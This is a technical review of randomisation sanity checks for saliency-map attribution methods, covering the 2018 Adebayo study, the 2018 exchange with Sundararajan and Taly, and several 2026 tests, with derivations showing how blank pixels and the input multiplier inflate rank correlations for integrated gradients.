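The main figure in the 2018 study shows the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, through the 17 steps of cascading randomisation on Inception v3. Adebayo and colleagues reported the similarity scores as curves and in words, so the table below gives directions of change rather than exact values.

| Method | Appearance of the map | Signed rank correlation | Absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG | Verdict of the study |
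|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Changed | About zero | Not discussed | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Outline still visible | About zero | High | Neither |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost unchanged | Little change | Little change | Fail |

The shape of the bird was still visible in the integrated gradients maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this likeness to the original maps, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Gradient × input, a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, behaved in the same way. The signed and absolute scores differed mainly because both methods multiply by the input image.

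On Inception v3, the signed curves of the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients coincide, so by that measure both methods responded equally to the new weights. The case against integrated gradients therefore depends on how the maps look and on the three measures that ignore signs or can miss a change in them.

SSIM alone would not have separated the methods that passed from those that failed. On Inception v3, the SSIM for Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, stayed about as high as for guided backpropagation. The study still counts Grad-CAM as passing because its maps changed in other ways.

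Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomised, and integrated gradients maps kept the visible structure of the image. The outline therefore cannot survive only because the cascade leaves the lower layers trained until late in the test, though all the other layers in each of these networks were still trained.

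The study's text describes a SmoothGrad result only for networks trained on shuffled labels, where the maps changed substantially. A 2026 test on a crop-disease classifier, described below, gives numerical results for random weights.

### Whether integrated gradients passed

Adebayo and colleagues list the vanilla gradient as passing and guided backpropagation as failing, but they put integrated gradients in neither group. It could be judged to pass based on the signed correlation, or to fail based on the absolute correlation and the visible outline.

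The data support the conclusion that the maps pass the randomisation test only for uses that depend on the signs of the scores. For example, a developer who wants to know which parts of a photograph count against the class "junco" would look at the negative scores, and random weights would give a different set of these. But a heatmap of absolute values would show the bird whether the weights were trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues warn that inspecting such maps by eye doesn't distinguish networks with the same structure but very different weights.

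For the signed map, scrambling only the signs of the scores is enough to bring the signed correlation to about zero. A signed correlation of zero therefore shows that the order of the signed scores depends on the weights, but not that their sizes do. The high absolute correlation suggests that much of the ranking by size comes from something other than the weights.

### Why guided backpropagation barely changes

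Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through every ReLU that was on, and guided backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive. If R is the signal that arrives at a unit from the layer above, the rule is:

guided signal = R if the unit was on and R > 0, otherwise 0

For example, if signals of 3 and −2 arrive at two units that were both on, ordinary backpropagation passes on 3 and −2, while guided backpropagation passes on 3 and 0.

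Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps did not change under cascading randomisation on any of their networks or data sets. They also tried the method on an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

A network with one hidden layer shows how this can happen. Leaving out the biases, its output and the two kinds of map are:

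f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x)

Vanilla gradient: the sum of aⱼwⱼ over all units that are on

Guided backpropagation: the sum of aⱼwⱼ over all units that are on and have aⱼ > 0

A unit is on only if wⱼ·x is positive, so even if all the weights are random, the units that are on have weights wⱼ that slightly resemble the picture, tending to be higher where its values are higher. In the vanilla gradient, the output weights aⱼ are as likely to be negative as positive, so these resemblances cancel out. Guided backpropagation removes the terms with negative aⱼ, so the resemblances add up to a rough copy of the picture.

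If all the weights come from normal distributions with mean zero, one can calculate how closely a guided backpropagation map copies the picture. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine similarity between a typical guided backpropagation map and the picture is about 0.7 with ten hidden units per pixel and about 0.95 with a hundred. For the vanilla gradient, it averages 0. Two random networks would produce similar guided backpropagation maps because both maps resemble the same picture.

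Nie, Zhang and Patel showed in 2018, according to Adebayo and colleagues, that under certain conditions guided backpropagation gives the same result with random Gaussian weights as with trained ones, and that it seems to partly recover the input. The first layer of a trained network often responds mainly to edges, which would explain why the recovered picture looks more like an outline than a photograph.

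### The tests from 2026

Four studies have results relevant to the three methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients on an ImageNet classifier. *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026) tested SmoothGrad on a classifier of leaf diseases, and *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) tested integrated gradients on a small network for medical images. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applied cascading randomisation to three large ImageNet classifiers, mainly to study a new way of comparing networks.

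| Study | Network | Weights replaced | Pictures | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and Loho | VGG16 | Last three layers | 566 photographs | Spearman, HOG, SSIM |
| Saini and Manikandan | MobileNetV2 | Cascade from the output down | 40 apple leaves | Spearman |
| Angelakis | Small vision transformer | All | 28 medical images | Spearman, cosine similarity, overlap of top patches, Jensen–Shannon divergence |
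| *Playing the Network Backward* | VGG-16, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | Cascade from the output down | 565 photographs | Spearman, HOG, distance between calculations |

All four studies use Spearman rank correlation, but this doesn't make their scores comparable. A score after replacing three layers measures something different from a score after replacing all of them, and the studies treat signs differently. The safest comparisons are between methods within one study, on the same measure and with the same treatment of signs.

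The amount of training may also matter. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) studied eleven networks and five attribution methods, including the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients, in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They found that pretraining a network on a large general collection of images made its maps depend more on the learned weights. A method might therefore do better in a randomisation test on a pretrained network than on one trained only on a few thousand pictures.

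### Gradients and integrated gradients on VGG16

Zimmermann and Loho used photographs from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet in which people have outlined the objects. They replaced the weights of the last three layers of VGG16 with Gaussian noise. These are the fully connected layers that turn the network's visual features into class scores, so all thirteen convolutional layers stayed trained. The average similarities between the maps before and after were:

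| Method | Spearman | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
| Gradient × input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |

Integrated gradients matches the pattern from 2018. Its rank correlation is low, but its HOG and SSIM scores are higher than the vanilla gradient's. Gradient × input again behaves almost identically.

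The vanilla gradient's rank correlation of 0.416 is harder to interpret. Zimmermann and Loho describe the measure as signed, and the two methods had the same signed correlation on Inception v3. But Zimmermann and Loho computed these maps with the default settings of Captum, a software library whose gradient function returns absolute values unless the user switches this off. The 0.416 is therefore probably an absolute correlation, while the 0.102 for integrated gradients is signed. If so, the difference between the two numbers is not evidence that the vanilla gradient depends less on the weights.

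The study did not run the randomisation test on guided backpropagation, but it did test deconvolution, which is similar. Both methods block negative signals at each ReLU, but deconvolution ignores whether the unit was on. Replacing three whole layers left the order of the pixels in deconvolution's maps almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.999.

Deconvolution's SSIM was only 0.481, lower than that of integrated gradients. Judging by SSIM alone, one would conclude that deconvolution depends more on the weights, which is clearly wrong. Its SSIM is probably low because the scale of the scores changed, which affects SSIM but not the ranking.

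Zimmermann and Loho found the same insensitivity in their own method, SplitLRP, which rewrites the network so that all its weights are zero or positive and then passes the output score back through the layers. Its rank correlations were between 0.999 and 1.000. They attribute the insensitivity to positive weights multiplying through many layers, which produces values so large that changes in the last layers become insignificant. Like guided backpropagation, SplitLRP has no negative signals to cancel the positive ones on the way back.

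### SmoothGrad on a crop-disease classifier

Saini and Manikandan trained MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, to recognise 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves. It classified 99.4% of the test pictures correctly. For SmoothGrad they averaged the gradients over 20 noisy copies of each picture, with noise of 10% of the input range, and used absolute values. They then randomised the network from the output down and measured the rank correlation with the original maps:

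| Layers randomised so far | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (output layer) | 0.746 | 0.392 |
| and block 18 | 0.808 | 0.365 |
| and blocks 14 to 17 | 0.321 | 0.291 |
| and blocks 10 to 13 | 0.234 | 0.145 |
| and blocks 6 to 9 | 0.202 | 0.178 |
| and blocks 0 to 5 (whole network) | 0.256 | 0.177 |

After the first two steps, the network's class scores had nothing to do with leaf diseases, but the SmoothGrad maps still correlated with the originals at about 0.75 and 0.81. Saini and Manikandan call this a partial failure. They conclude that low-level image structure determines much of the map, regardless of what the classifier learned.

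The later rows of the table only partly support this explanation. Low-level image structure, such as edges and patches of colour, would remain after full randomisation, but by then the correlation had fallen to 0.256. It dropped steeply when blocks 14 to 17 were randomised. More likely, the ranking depends heavily on trained features in those middle and upper blocks, and a random classifier still passes signals back through them. If so, SmoothGrad would be a poor way to look for faults in the last layers of this network, but a better way to look for faults lower down.

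The type of picture could also have raised the correlations. Each photograph shows a single leaf on a plain background, with the leaf covering about 60% of the frame on average. Two maps that ranked every leaf pixel above every background pixel, but were otherwise random, would have a rank correlation of 0.72, close to the observed values. The real maps separated leaf from background much less cleanly, with only 70% of the total SmoothGrad score falling on the leaf, so this effect can explain only part of the similarity. The study also used only 40 pictures, all of apple leaves, and gives no margins of error for this test, so the rise from 0.746 to 0.808 may be due to chance.

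This result affects how to interpret SmoothGrad's apparent success at finding diseased tissue. Its highest-scoring pixel lay on diseased tissue in 62% of the pictures, against about 16% for a random pixel. Saini and Manikandan caution that diseased spots contrast strongly with the rest of the leaf in colour and texture, so a method that mostly responded to the image would often find them too. They also marked the diseased tissue automatically by colour, so the score is only approximate.

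### Integrated gradients on a small vision transformer

Angelakis tested a vision transformer with about 250,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. It divides each picture into 196 square patches, and every attribution method produced one score per patch. The randomisation test used four pictures from each of seven medical collections, including blood cells, chest X-rays and retinal scans. For integrated gradients with 32 steps, full randomisation gave these results:

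| Measure | Integrated gradients | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.086 | 0 if the rankings are unrelated |
| Overlap of the top 10% of patches | 0.225 | About 0.10 by chance |
| Cosine similarity | 0.628 | 1 if the maps are proportional |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.089 | 0 if the maps are identical |

The high cosine similarity is weak evidence that the maps are alike, because two unrelated maps without negative scores can easily reach such values. For example, two maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Angelakis reports a clearer example from the same test, in which the network's built-in explanation kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, although its rank correlation was −0.163 and its top patches overlapped no more than expected by chance.

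Angelakis describes integrated gradients as the most clearly parameter-sensitive method on all four measures. The study's table supports this for cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence, where its maps changed more than those of the other five methods. On the overlap of the top patches, they changed less than those of four other methods. The overlap of 0.225 means the two maps shared four or five of their 20 highest-scoring patches, when chance would give about two. The two maps' overall patch rankings were close to unrelated, but some of the most prominent patches stayed the same.

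This result is more favourable than the one from 2018, but the two tests differ. This one scores patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which are too coarse to show the fine outline that survived on Inception v3, and it uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The result is also uncertain because it comes from only 28 pictures.

### ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16

*Playing the Network Backward* reports cascading randomisation tests on two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and on ViT-B/16, a much larger vision transformer than the one Angelakis tested. Maps from some attribution methods kept part of their structure even when the whole network was random, which agrees with Adebayo and colleagues and with a 2020 study by Sixt and colleagues.

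On ViT-B/16, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the highest rank correlation, 0.454, and a HOG correlation of 0.469. LRP methods divide the output score among the units of each layer in turn. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad were among the main methods in the paper's comparison, so their rank correlations on this network should be lower.

On VGG-16, another form of LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.341 and a HOG correlation of 0.457. This gives some indirect evidence about integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues note that this form of LRP is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks without biases. Gradient × input gave nearly the same results as integrated gradients in both of the tests above that included it. VGG-16 has biases, so the match between this form of LRP and gradient × input is only approximate.

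*Playing the Network Backward* also compares networks without using their maps. The gradient is a sum over all paths from the output back to the pixels, and the paper turns these paths into a probability distribution, in which paths with larger weights are more likely. The Hellinger distance between the distributions P and Q of two networks is then:

H = √(1 − Σ √(P(path) × Q(path)))

The distance is 0 if both networks give every path the same probability, and 1 if they have no paths in common. For example, if a trained network puts all its probability on one path to a pixel, and a random network puts all its probability on a different path to the same pixel, the distance is still 1.

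Randomising only the output layer produced a large distance on all three networks. As more layers became random, the distance levelled off close to its value for a fully random network, which was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the version that corresponds to the gradient. Whether a picture's maps stayed similar was almost unrelated to its distance, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.19.

The calculation behind a map can therefore change almost completely while the map changes much less. According to the paper, this does not excuse methods that fail the usual test, because their maps are still inadequate for debugging.

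## What happens to the maps when labels are randomised

In the label randomisation test, a network is trained on labels that have nothing to do with the pictures, so it still learns, unlike a network whose weights are replaced with random values. In 2018 tests, vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad maps from networks trained this way differed substantially from those of normally trained ones. Integrated gradients maps differed mainly in the signs of their scores and still showed the object.

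### The procedure

The tester shuffles the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 7 might carry the label 2. This keeps the number of pictures in each class the same but breaks the link between what a picture shows and its label. The tester then trains a new network with the same architecture on the shuffled labels.

Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. On MNIST, no rule about the shapes of digits could achieve that, so the network has to memorise individual pictures. On test pictures, where memorising doesn't help, its accuracy is no better than guessing. The 95% threshold matters because a network that failed to fit the shuffled labels might differ little from an untrained one, and the test would then largely repeat the parameter randomisation test.

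The attribution method then produces maps of the same test pictures for the normally trained network and the one that memorised randomised labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two sets of maps by eye and by the rank correlation of their signed and absolute values.

If a method's maps stay the same when the labels are randomised, the method cannot explain anything that depends on the link between pictures and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If the maps still looked the same, they could not have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

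### Networks that memorise

The idea came from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues studied why large networks perform well on new pictures. They gave every training picture in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained several standard networks without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network matched 100% of the random labels, as it did the true ones. Its accuracy on test pictures was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes, compared with 85.75% after training on the true labels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

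Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that a network's size and training method cannot by themselves explain its performance on new pictures, since both were the same in the two cases. Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of network as a comparison for attribution maps.

A memorising network is very different from one with random weights, because training organises its weights around the pictures. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the first layer's weights come to reflect the main ways the training pictures vary, even if the labels are random. They observed this in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with both random and true labels. They suggest that it happens with true labels because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about the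 class of the whole picture.

Training on random labels can help a network learn true labels later. Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 other images with true ones. In some set-ups, the second training went faster than from a random start, even after they corrected for the size of the weights. In others it went more slowly, because the later layers had become too specialised to the memorised labels.

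The memorising network and the normally trained one may therefore have similar early layers and differ mainly in the later ones. If so, an attribution method that depends mostly on the early layers could give similar maps for both networks, even if randomising all the weights changes its maps.

### The results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on their small convolutional network and their fully connected network, using both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They described the results in words and showed the correlations as bar charts. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes through their maps of a handwritten 0 method by method. Together, the two accounts give the following picture:

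| Method | Change after training on shuffled labels | Is the 0 still clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Substantial | No, the map looks more random |
| SmoothGrad | Substantial | No, the map looks more random |
| Integrated gradients | Mainly in the signs | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Mainly in the signs | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Visible, but most of the digit keeps positive scores | Yes |

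The textbook counts the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad as passing. This is a better result for SmoothGrad than on the crop-disease classifier, where it partly failed the test with random weights. The two tests used different networks, pictures and kinds of randomisation, so the results are compatible.

Integrated gradients behaved much as it had with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues found the digit's shape especially prominent on MNIST, where the background is zero, but saw similar effects on Fashion-MNIST. They warn that an analyst could easily mistake an integrated gradients map from the memorising network for a legitimate explanation. According to the textbook, the 0 was still visible even when integrated gradients was combined with SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input.

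### Removing the input multiplier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the label test on MNIST with two versions of integrated gradients. The usual version kept the pattern of the input, while the version without the input multiplier showed almost none of it and looked random. Adding SmoothGrad changed neither result. The visible digit therefore came from the multiplier, not from the gradients of the memorising network. They presented the maps only as pictures, without a numerical measure of similarity.

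The test was also run on text. One copy of the language model BERT learned to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and a second copy learned from shuffled labels. The integrated gradients scores for the words looked quite different in the two models, whereas the MNIST maps did not.

The difference probably comes from how integrated gradients handles words. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and the method scores each number. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added these scores to get one for the whole word. Positive and negative scores can cancel out in this sum, and the numbers themselves form no pattern that a person would recognise. In an image, however, each pixel's multiplier appears at that pixel's position. Kokhlikyan and colleagues gave this explanation for their parameter randomisation results, but it applies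 equally well to shuffled labels.

### Why similar maps can be right

A network that memorises random labels has still learned something, because it has to use the pictures to recall their labels. If one handwritten 7 has the label 3 and another has the label 8, the network must tell them apart by details such as the slant or thickness of the strokes. A pixel that is black in every training picture cannot help. An accurate map for this network might therefore highlight the digit, as an accurate map for a normal network would. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* makes too strong a claim when it holds that a network trained on random labels should produce maps without information.

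Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make a similar argument about random weights. An MNIST picture contains only the digit, so two maps can both be correct in highlighting it, and their similarity is then not evidence for or against the attribution method. The paper's experiments did not cover shuffled labels, but the argument is at least as strong there, since a network that memorises such labels has learned to tell the digits apart.

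The two-pixel classifier is too small to memorise much, but it can illustrate the point. Suppose that training on shuffled labels changed its weights from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). At the picture (2, 0), the maps would be:

| Method | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 1 | (0.16, 0.84) | (−0.16, 0.84) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

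The logit changes from 1 to −1, and the bright pixel accounts for the whole logit in both cases. The integrated gradients map therefore correctly assigns the full score to that pixel, and only the sign changes. Someone who looked only at absolute values would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the method is insensitive to training.

Yona and Greenfeld avoid this ambiguity by using different true labels instead of shuffled ones. In one experiment, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some MNIST pictures and left the others unchanged. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy on test pictures. Vanilla gradient maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The two networks needed different parts of the same picture, so the experiment could show whether the maps highlighted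 the right part, which a test with shuffled labels cannot do.

### Why different maps prove little

As with random weights, a method can pass the label test without being accurate. Sarpong and Commey consider both tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still give maps that are useless for a practical task.

Part of the change may also come from retraining the network, whatever labels it learns from. The test compares two separately trained networks, and Ye and Farnia's two ImageNet networks had very different vanilla gradient maps even though both had learned from true labels. A better test would include a second network trained on the true labels from a different random start. Only change beyond the difference between the two true-label networks would then be attributed to the random labels. The 2018 procedure doesn't include this comparison, so it cannot show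 how much of the change in the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad maps came from retraining alone.

Randomising the labels also changes what the classes mean. The logit for "0" measures evidence that the picture shows a zero in the normal network, but similarity to an arbitrary set of digits labelled "0" in the memorising network. An accurate method should usually give different scores for the two, but any method whose scores differ passes the test, even if the scores are inaccurate.

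### Cost and later use

Randomising the weights of an existing network takes almost no time, while the label test requires training a new one. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of methods for brain scans, describes the test as time-consuming because training on shuffled labels takes longer and needs its own settings. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that training took longer only by a small constant factor and usually worked with the original settings. The exception was their AlexNet network, which failed to fit random labels when they used weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. The extra work therefore depends on the network, but even an easy second training run takes a lot of compute for a large model. This is probably why researchers have mostly run the test on small data sets.

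Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) made this compromise in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. For the parameter randomisation test, the team used detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For the label test, they switched to a smaller collection of marine debris images to save training time. They gave the objects random class labels, added noise to the positions of the boxes, and trained the detector until it scored 80% on the training pictures.

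They concluded that none of their methods failed, including guided backpropagation and integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad. But they judged the maps by eye and counted changes in texture and in the overall size of the scores as differences. In their examples for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the largest scores of the two detectors differed by a factor of more than ten trillion. Rank correlation is unaffected by such a difference, and rescaling the maps removes it. The map for a chain also changed substantially in other ways, but some maps differed only in texture and in the size of the scores. Their standard was more lenient than the one from 2018, so the result is weak evidence that integrated gradients does better on detectors.

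Nobody appears to have published a label randomisation test of the three methods on an image classifier in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still shuffle labels for other purposes. For example, *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs* (Na and Ahn, 2026) used shuffled labels as a control to help show that a network for classifying knee fractures had trained for long enough.

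The closest recent work on attribution maps is the 2026 study by Clark and colleagues, which included integrated gradients but not the vanilla gradient or SmoothGrad. They kept the true labels and changed only whether one image feature was linked to them. In their watermark experiment, the weight integrated gradients gave to the watermark area barely depended on whether the watermark had been a clue in training. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained 70% of the variation in that weight.

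A second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one version of the training data, Clark and colleagues darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures, which made brightness a clue to the class. The network relied on brightness heavily, and its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on pictures where brightness was no longer a clue. Yet the share of the integrated gradients scores that went to brightness, rather than to hue and saturation, was about the same as for networks trained without the clue. That share depended mainly on how bright the test picture was.

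These results suggest that, for integrated gradients, the size of the scores often depends more on the picture than on what the network learned from the labels. The signs could still reflect what it learned, because the watermark comparison used absolute values and the signs changed most in the 2018 label test.

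## How signs, blank pixels and the input multiplier affect integrated gradients

In both randomisation tests, the signs of the integrated gradients scores changed, but their sizes still outlined the picture. This happened mainly because pixels that match the baseline score zero for every network, the input multiplier tends to give larger scores to pixels that differ a lot from the baseline, and absolute values hide changes of sign. Two of the researchers who devised integrated gradients raised these points in 2018, in reply to the first version of the test.

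### The exchange of 2018

The test first appeared in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which Adebayo and colleagues presented at a conference workshop. They claimed that trained and random networks give visually and quantitatively similar maps. On Inception v3, the rank correlations for integrated gradients and the vanilla gradient fell at first, then stayed steady as more of the network was randomised.

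Sundararajan and Taly examined this claim for integrated gradients on MNIST. They did not try to show that attribution methods are trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown the opposite. In their view, two choices in the analysis had produced the similarity. The workshop paper took absolute values before ranking the scores, and it included pixels that score zero because they match the baseline. They randomised a small convolutional network from the output layer down and averaged the correlations over 50 pictures. The result depended almost entirely on which scores they ranked:

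| Scores ranked | Pixels included | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute | Non-blank only | About 0.4 |
| Signed | All | 0 |

The conference paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, addressed part of this criticism. Adebayo and colleagues reported correlations for both signed and absolute values, and described the conflict between how the maps look and how their scores rank. They also changed their assessment of the vanilla gradient from surprisingly consistent to sensitive. But they still ranked every pixel, so their absolute-value correlations for integrated gradients on MNIST include blank pixels.

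### Pixels that score zero for every network

The two-pixel example also reproduces the split result. With a black baseline, the integrated gradients map of the picture (2, 0) is (w1, 0), so the black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. If signs are ignored, the bright pixel always ranks first and the correlation between any two networks is 1, unless w1 is exactly zero. With signs kept, the correlation is 1 when w1 has the same sign in both networks and −1 when it does not, which averages to zero over random weights that are as often negative as positive.

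An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and nearly 80% of them are typically black. With a black baseline, more than 600 pixels are therefore tied at zero in both maps. To calculate how this affects the absolute rank correlation, suppose a fraction k of the pixels score zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated between the maps. Let the ranks run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), so that their average is 1/2.

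The zeros share the average position k/2, which is (1 − k)/2 below the overall average. The other pixels are spread evenly between k and 1, so on average they are k/2 above it. For a large number of pixels, the covariance of the two rankings is:

k × ((1 − k)/2)² + (1 − k) × (k/2)² = k(1 − k)/4

The variance of each ranking contains the same amount, plus the spread of the non-zero pixels among themselves:

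k(1 − k)/4 + (1 − k)³/12

The covariance has no such extra term, because the two maps put the non-zero pixels in unrelated orders. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

ρ = 3k / (3k + (1 − k)²)

| Share of pixels that are zero in both maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.98 |

Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation, using pairs of random positive maps the size of an MNIST picture. When half the pixels were zero in both maps, the correlation was above 0.8, in line with the formula.

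A correlation of 0.98 on MNIST is therefore almost no evidence about the network, because the digit's pixels barely affect the score. Even if two maps ranked the non-blank pixels in opposite orders, the correlation would still be 0.97. SSIM has the same problem, because any patch in which both maps are zero has an SSIM of exactly 1.

These zeros are correct as contributions, but they would be the same for any network, so they carry no information about this one. The background of a digit could matter a great deal to the network's output, even when an integrated gradients map seems to show that the network uses only the strokes. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the strokes missing on its left side, so the blank pixels there may be strong evidence for a 3. Sarpong and Commey warn that using a baseline of zero, still a common default, confuses importance to the model with difference from zero.

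A reviewer of the conference paper by Adebayo and colleagues thought this was the main reason to avoid methods that multiply by the input, and regarded the similarity under randomisation as a side effect. Zero has a natural meaning in MNIST, where it marks the absence of a stroke, but the reviewer saw no reason to treat black differently from grey or white in a photograph. The colour that zero represents also depends on how the software encodes the picture. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, for example, zero is a medium grey.

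One way to reduce the problem is to rank only the pixels that differ from the baseline, as Sundararajan and Taly did. This corrects the measurement but leaves the map unchanged. The other is to change the baseline, which alters the map itself. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) recommends expected gradients because they use many baselines, so no single pixel value has to count as unimportant. On MNIST, however, the corners are black in almost every picture, so they would still score close to zero.

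### How the multiplier affects the other pixels

Without the blank pixels, the absolute correlation on MNIST was still about 0.4, which Sundararajan and Taly attribute to the input multiplier. Once the output layer is random, the gradient is effectively random, so the map amounts to the image multiplied by random numbers. Two such maps still correlate in absolute value because both are multiplied by the same image.

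They measured how much similarity this produces on its own. Pairs of such maps, made from the same picture but different random numbers, had an average absolute correlation of 0.424 on non-blank pixels (99% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). The correlation between the trained network's maps and those of the randomised networks levelled off at about the same value.

In the two-pixel example, the input multiplier tends to make the ranking of the scores follow brightness even when the weights are random. For the picture (0.5, 1), neither pixel has reached the flat part of h, so the integrated gradients map with a black baseline is (0.5·w1, w2). If both weights come from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the brighter pixel gets the larger absolute score about 70% of the time. This rises to 94% if the darker pixel's brightness is 0.1 instead of 0.5.

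The size of the effect therefore depends on how much brightness varies between the pixels. If all the non-blank pixels were equally bright, the multiplier would not affect their order, and the correlation between two random maps would average zero. If the brightnesses and the sizes of the random numbers were all spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation would be about 0.47. So the measured 0.424 is an ordinary value for a picture with various shades of grey, and other pictures would give different values.

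The formula for blank pixels can include the multiplier as well. If r is the correlation among the non-blank pixels, the correlation over all pixels becomes:

ρ = (3k + r(1 − k)²) / (3k + (1 − k)²)

With k = 0.8 and r = 0.424, this gives 0.99, which matches the near-perfect absolute correlation that prompted the dispute. The blank pixels and the multiplier are therefore enough to explain all of that correlation on MNIST.

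Two random gradients would also give the remaining 0.4, so the sizes of the scores changed about as much as the multiplier allows. The 0.4 is therefore not evidence that the sizes depend only partly on the weights. A fair test of absolute scores has to use 0.4 as its baseline instead of zero.

For photographs, which usually contain few pixels at exactly the baseline value, the input multiplier matters more than the zeros. Adebayo and colleagues tested its effect by replacing the gradient with noise. They multiplied the same picture by two different random vectors and compared the products using all their similarity measures. Their conference submission reported the results for MNIST. The reviewer who objected to the special role of zero suspected that these results depended on the large black areas, and expected strong noise to lower the rank correlation considerably on ImageNet. In the published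 version, they repeated the experiment on ImageNet and found that the picture still dominated the product, even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods using this multiplier might mostly return the input whenever the gradients look like noise.

This experiment shows that the multiplier alone can produce the similarity. It does not show how much of the similarity between real maps comes from the multiplier, since a trained network's gradient is not pure noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues investigated this question by removing the multiplier from integrated gradients on an Inception network. They randomised the network from the top down, with ten random draws at each layer.

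From the third layer onwards, the maps without the multiplier looked random, while the usual maps still showed the structure of the picture. The SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost half as high without the multiplier as with it, and averages over ten pictures showed a similar pattern. DeepLift and Gradient SHAP, which also normally multiply by the input, responded to the new weights too once the multiplier was removed. The multiplier therefore accounts for roughly half of the SSIM, and the rest must come from other sources, such as the network's architecture or SSIM's tendency to score nearly blank patches as similar.

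The rank correlation, by contrast, fell close to zero for both versions of integrated gradients as soon as the last layer was randomised. Someone who looked only at this number would not have noticed that only one version kept the outline of the picture.

Smilkov and colleagues warned about the multiplier in 2017, before the randomisation tests existed. They noted that multiplying the gradient by the picture makes maps look simpler and sharper, but that some of the sharpness may come from the picture itself. An edge between black and white can appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there.

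They nevertheless saw a good reason to multiply, because in a linear model a pixel contributes its value times its weight. Removing the multiplier makes an integrated gradients map more sensitive to the weights, but the map then no longer satisfies completeness. Smilkov and colleagues showed their own maps with and without the multiplier.

### Why the signed correlation falls to zero

With random weights, each score is about equally likely to be positive or negative, so the signed rank correlation between these scores and the trained model's averages about zero, however similar their magnitudes are.

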